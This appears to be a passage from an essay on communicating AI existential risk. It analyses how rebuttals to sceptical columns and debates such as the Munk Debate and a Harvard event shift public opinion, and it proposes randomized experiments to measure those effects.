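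These are good reasons to think the worry is sincere, especially the second, because nobody can inflate the share price of a company that doesn't exist yet. But a sincere worry can still be useful to a company. A month later, many of the best-known campaigners against AI risk signed a statement accusing Anthropic of using safety to court investors and win favourable rules, which is roughly half of the cynics' argument. A campaigner who tells the public that the corporate motive is a myth now has to explain why so many allies disagree. It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that the danger doesn't depend on who profits from talking about it.

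### Sceptics who answer warnings

Rebuttals are also aimed at people who warn about AI risk. Coxon had written that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, and then told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus began his answer by defending Coxon against people who spread false stories about his career and called him a Democratic operative. He accepted Coxon's thread as useful testimony about what people inside the companies think. He rejected only the forecast, and argued that a constant focus on the end of the world had made AI's real harms worse. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give little support to that claim, at least as it applies to what the public worries about.

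This rebuttal is more careful than Alexander's letter. A viewer impressed by Coxon could accept it without deciding that Coxon was a liar or a fool.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote a rebuttal of the method of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, complaining that a reader would expect it to be full of evidence and instead finds vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies. They have a stake in the matter, and open by mentioning that their critics say their work will destroy the world. Their objection resembles AI researchers' complaints about speculation in Gates and Burns's study, so it may appeal to technical readers more than another dispute about probabilities would.

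MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers a talk in which the web developer Maciej Cegłowski urged people to doubt the assumptions behind AI safety, and to doubt even more the extreme attitudes those assumptions seem to produce. It addresses the talk's broader implications separately from the talk's arguments about whether the core idea is right. This separation is useful because a listener may find people who worry about AI odd and still have no reason to think they are mistaken.

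### A dispute between experts

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued in MIT Technology Review that experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat. He had asked fellows of a leading AI association when they expected it to arrive, and most answered either in more than 25 years or never. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that someone can expect superintelligence in thirty years and still worry about it now, so a poll about dates could not show that experts were unworried.

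Etzioni ran a research institute and Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook, so neither side could win by questioning the other's credentials. They argued about what a poll had measured, which a reader with no technical knowledge could follow. In a dispute like this, neither side is answering non-experts, so a campaigner who tells the public to trust the experts has to specify which experts they mean.

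### The audience mismatch

Dafoe and Russell also had the advantage of publishing in the same outlet as Etzioni. Most of the other replies appeared elsewhere. Alexander answered a Quillette letter in his own newsletter, Marcus answered a television interview in his, and MIRI answered a talk on its blog. Barnett and colleagues' reply to a widely publicised book circulated on the Effective Altruism Forum. If someone answers a newspaper column on a technical forum, most of the column's readers will never see the reply, and many who do see it won't have read the column.

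The last section's formula for net benefit can be written in terms of four numbers. Let R be the number of people who read the reply, and p the share of readers whom the column persuades. The overlap, o, is the share of the reply's readers who had already read the column. The repair, r, is the share of persuaded readers whom the reply wins back. If people who first meet the column's argument in the reply react as though they had read both, then:

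minds won back = R × p × o × r

minds lost = R × p × (1 − o) × (1 − r)

net gain = R × p × (o + r − 1)

The reply does more good than harm only if two shares add up to more than 100%: the share of its audience who had already read the column, and the share of persuaded readers it wins back. If it wins back half of the persuaded readers, more than half of its audience must already have read the column.

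Suppose a column dismissing AI risk reaches 500,000 people and persuades 50,000 of them. This 10% rate is half the average in the op-ed experiment. Suppose also that a reply wins back half of the persuaded readers it reaches. The readership and overlap figures in the table are invented, because writers and outlets rarely publish such figures.

| Where the reply appears | Readers of the reply | Overlap | Minds won back | Minds lost | Net gain |
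|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical forum | 10,000 | 20% | 100 | 400 | −300 |
| Popular newsletter | 100,000 | 30% | 1,500 | 3,500 | −2,000 |
| Same newspaper, a week later | 200,000 | 60% | 6,000 | 4,000 | +2,000 |
| Link underneath the column | 50,000 | 100% | 2,500 | 0 | +2,500 |

The forum reply wins back 100 of the 50,000 people the column persuaded, or 0.2%. Even the newspaper reply wins back only 12%. Only a tenth of the column's readers click on the link, but it has the best overall result because it doesn't introduce the column to anyone new.

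The losses in the first two rows are probably too high. Forum regulars have usually heard the sceptical arguments before, and a hostile summary of a column is less persuasive than the column. A reply can also make a new reader more worried than they were to begin with, as an ordinary op-ed might. But even with lower losses, the forum reply's main problem is that it reaches only 2,000 of the column's 500,000 readers.

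A forum reply may be more useful for preparing other people to make the argument. A researcher can use its best point in an interview the next day, and a journalist might quote it. The writer can also correct mistakes before many people have seen them. These benefits do not depend on how many of the column's readers changed their minds.

Persuading a columnist may sometimes be easier than persuading the column's readers. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania wrote that conversations with Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson had shifted his views on AI risk "quite a bit". They made him more sceptical, but conversations like these would work equally well in the other direction. He then published the emails, so his readers saw the argument too. This is one man's account of his own thinking, and Pinker's views on AI doom seem not to have changed after years of similar correspondence.

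### The Munk Debate

Two live events come closest to measuring what happens when an audience hears both an argument about AI risk and the objections to it. At the first, held in a sold-out Toronto concert hall on 22 June 2023, Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*). The organisers described all four as AI experts, so the debate did not test rebuttals to non-experts.

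Before the debate, 67% of the audience backed the motion, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the audience had to vote later by email. According to von Wendt (2023), *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, the video shows support falling to 61%, but a commenter reported that the organisers had since posted a final count of 64%. The commenter gave the opponents' gain as 4 points, and guessed that rounding explained why it wasn't 3. The best figure is 3 points, because the organisers' results page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), gives that swing and it agrees with the published percentages.

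The net swing of 3 points doesn't show how many people changed their minds, although Munk Debates (2023) wrote in a summary of the result that only 3% of the audience had. If 13% had moved against the motion and 10% towards it, nearly a quarter of the audience would have changed sides and the swing would still have been 3 points.

The swing may not reflect the debate at all. The organisers did not publish the number of email votes. If 500 people voted and they were a random sample of the audience, chance could move the result by about 4 points. The voters may not have been a random sample, because people who vote by email after they get home probably care more than those who don't.

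Von Wendt, who called himself heavily biased in favour of the motion, still thought LeCun and Mitchell had come across well. LeCun accepted that superintelligence was possible but thought people would build it safely, and he may have seemed moderate beside Mitchell, who dismissed the whole danger. Von Wendt concluded that campaigners can't rely on technical arguments alone and need to answer familiar objections, such as that people have always feared new technology. This is sensible advice for speakers, but a 3-point swing is weak evidence for it.

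One comment under von Wendt's post suggests that dismissing the other side's case in a rebuttal can alienate readers who are open to persuasion. The commenter had agreed with the sceptics and thought their points were the strongest, but still moved towards Bengio during the debate. After reading von Wendt's summary, which treated the sceptics' case as obviously weaker, the commenter came away thinking that LessWrong was an echo chamber. Von Wendt had also listed 10–50% as Bengio's probability of existential risk. Bengio commented that this was an estimate for superhuman AI, and von Wendt corrected it.

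### The Harvard event

The second event was the talk at Harvard in March 2026, where the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing and so may be better able to understand human values. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

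The rise in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one afterward, and 6 gave a lower one. The table, from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, shows that the change was smaller among people who knew more about the subject. It leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject.

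| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among experts comes from two people. The pattern in the other rows is more convincing and suggests that a campaigner gains more from addressing newcomers than from addressing people who already follow the debate. The newcomers started with about the same estimates as everyone else, so different starting points do not explain why they moved more.

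About 180 people attended, so the matched answers cover only half the audience. Kestin and Soares also wrote the study, so the speaker and his interviewer were measuring the effect of their own event. But the polling was anonymous, which would have made it easier to disagree with them.

Neither event isolates the effect of a rebuttal. In Toronto, the audience heard both sides' arguments and replies before the final vote, so the vote reflects their combined effect. The same 3-point swing could have occurred if LeCun and Mitchell had made half the audience doubt the danger and Bengio and Tegmark had then won nearly all of those people back. At Harvard, the audience heard Soares's argument before any objections, but nobody measured opinion between the talk and his answers. His replies to Kestin may have added to the effect of the talk, or the objections may have reduced it. To tell which, the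 researchers would have needed to have some randomly chosen people leave after the first 13 minutes and compare their opinions with those of the people who stayed.

### The missing experiment

None of the AI experiments described so far randomly assigned people to read a commentator's argument with or without a reply. The Existential Risk Observatory, Johanna, Hoes and Gilardi, and Field all tested warnings. AI Impacts removed the counterarguments from its survey after the first round, but that compared different rounds, and the counterarguments were short notes rather than replies to a published article. Schmid and Betsch did randomly assign people to see replies, but the replies addressed claims about vaccines and climate.

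There isn't even a before-and-after study of policymakers. Tyler Johnston, who founded a group that monitors AI companies, has claimed that attacks on AI safety campaigners influenced politicians after Coxon's resignation, writing in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) that these arguments "have gained sway with multiple politicians, and even the White House itself". He may be right, but a politician who already opposed regulation could repeat the arguments without having changed position. Nobody has compared politicians who saw the attacks with similar ones who did not.

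An experiment on the public would be fairly simple. Researchers could take a real sceptical column and real replies to it and randomly assign people to six groups.

| Group | What people read | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| A | An article on another subject | Baseline |
| B | The column | Compared with A, the column's effect |
| C | The column, then a topic rebuttal | Compared with B, the repair |
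| D | The column, then a technique rebuttal | Compared with B, the repair |
| E | The topic rebuttal alone | Compared with A, the effect on people who missed the column |
| F | The column, then an ordinary article about AI risk that ignores it | Compared with C, whether rebutting is better than making one's own case |

Results from Group E would replace the most doubtful assumption in the example above, that readers who first see the column in a reply are worse off. Group F matters most to a campaigner who has one afternoon to write something. If Groups C and F ended up with the same views, there would be little reason to mention the columnist.

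All participants should answer questions about a checkable fact in the column, the chance of catastrophe, their support for a particular law, the priority they give to AI, and their trust in the columnist. Since nobody knows the true chance of catastrophe, researchers should also run the experiment in reverse, with an alarming essay and a sceptic's reply. They could then report how much each reply changed people's answers without deciding in advance which direction of change counts as a correction.

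The experiment would need about 700 people per group, or 4,200 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a reply that moved opinion back by 0.15 standard deviations. If only half of that effect remained a month later, researchers would need about 2,800 people per group at the second interview. They could reduce these numbers considerably by also asking the main questions before the reading.

All of these people would still be reading what they were told to read. To account for the many people who read a column but never read the reply, a magazine could put a link to the reply underneath the column for a random half of its visitors, then invite both halves to take a short survey. The average effect would be small because most visitors would ignore the link, but it would be the effect a campaigner gets in practice.

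A study of how rebuttals affect policymakers could follow the design of Schiff and Schiff, who emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. After a sceptical column appeared, researchers could send a random third of offices a one-page reply to it, another third an equally long briefing that didn't mention it, and the rest nothing. They could record which offices asked for a meeting, and search the legislators' speeches over the following year for the column's checkable claims. Few legislators would repeat any particular claim, as Nyhan and Reifler found when they counted false statements, so meeting requests would probably tell researchers more.
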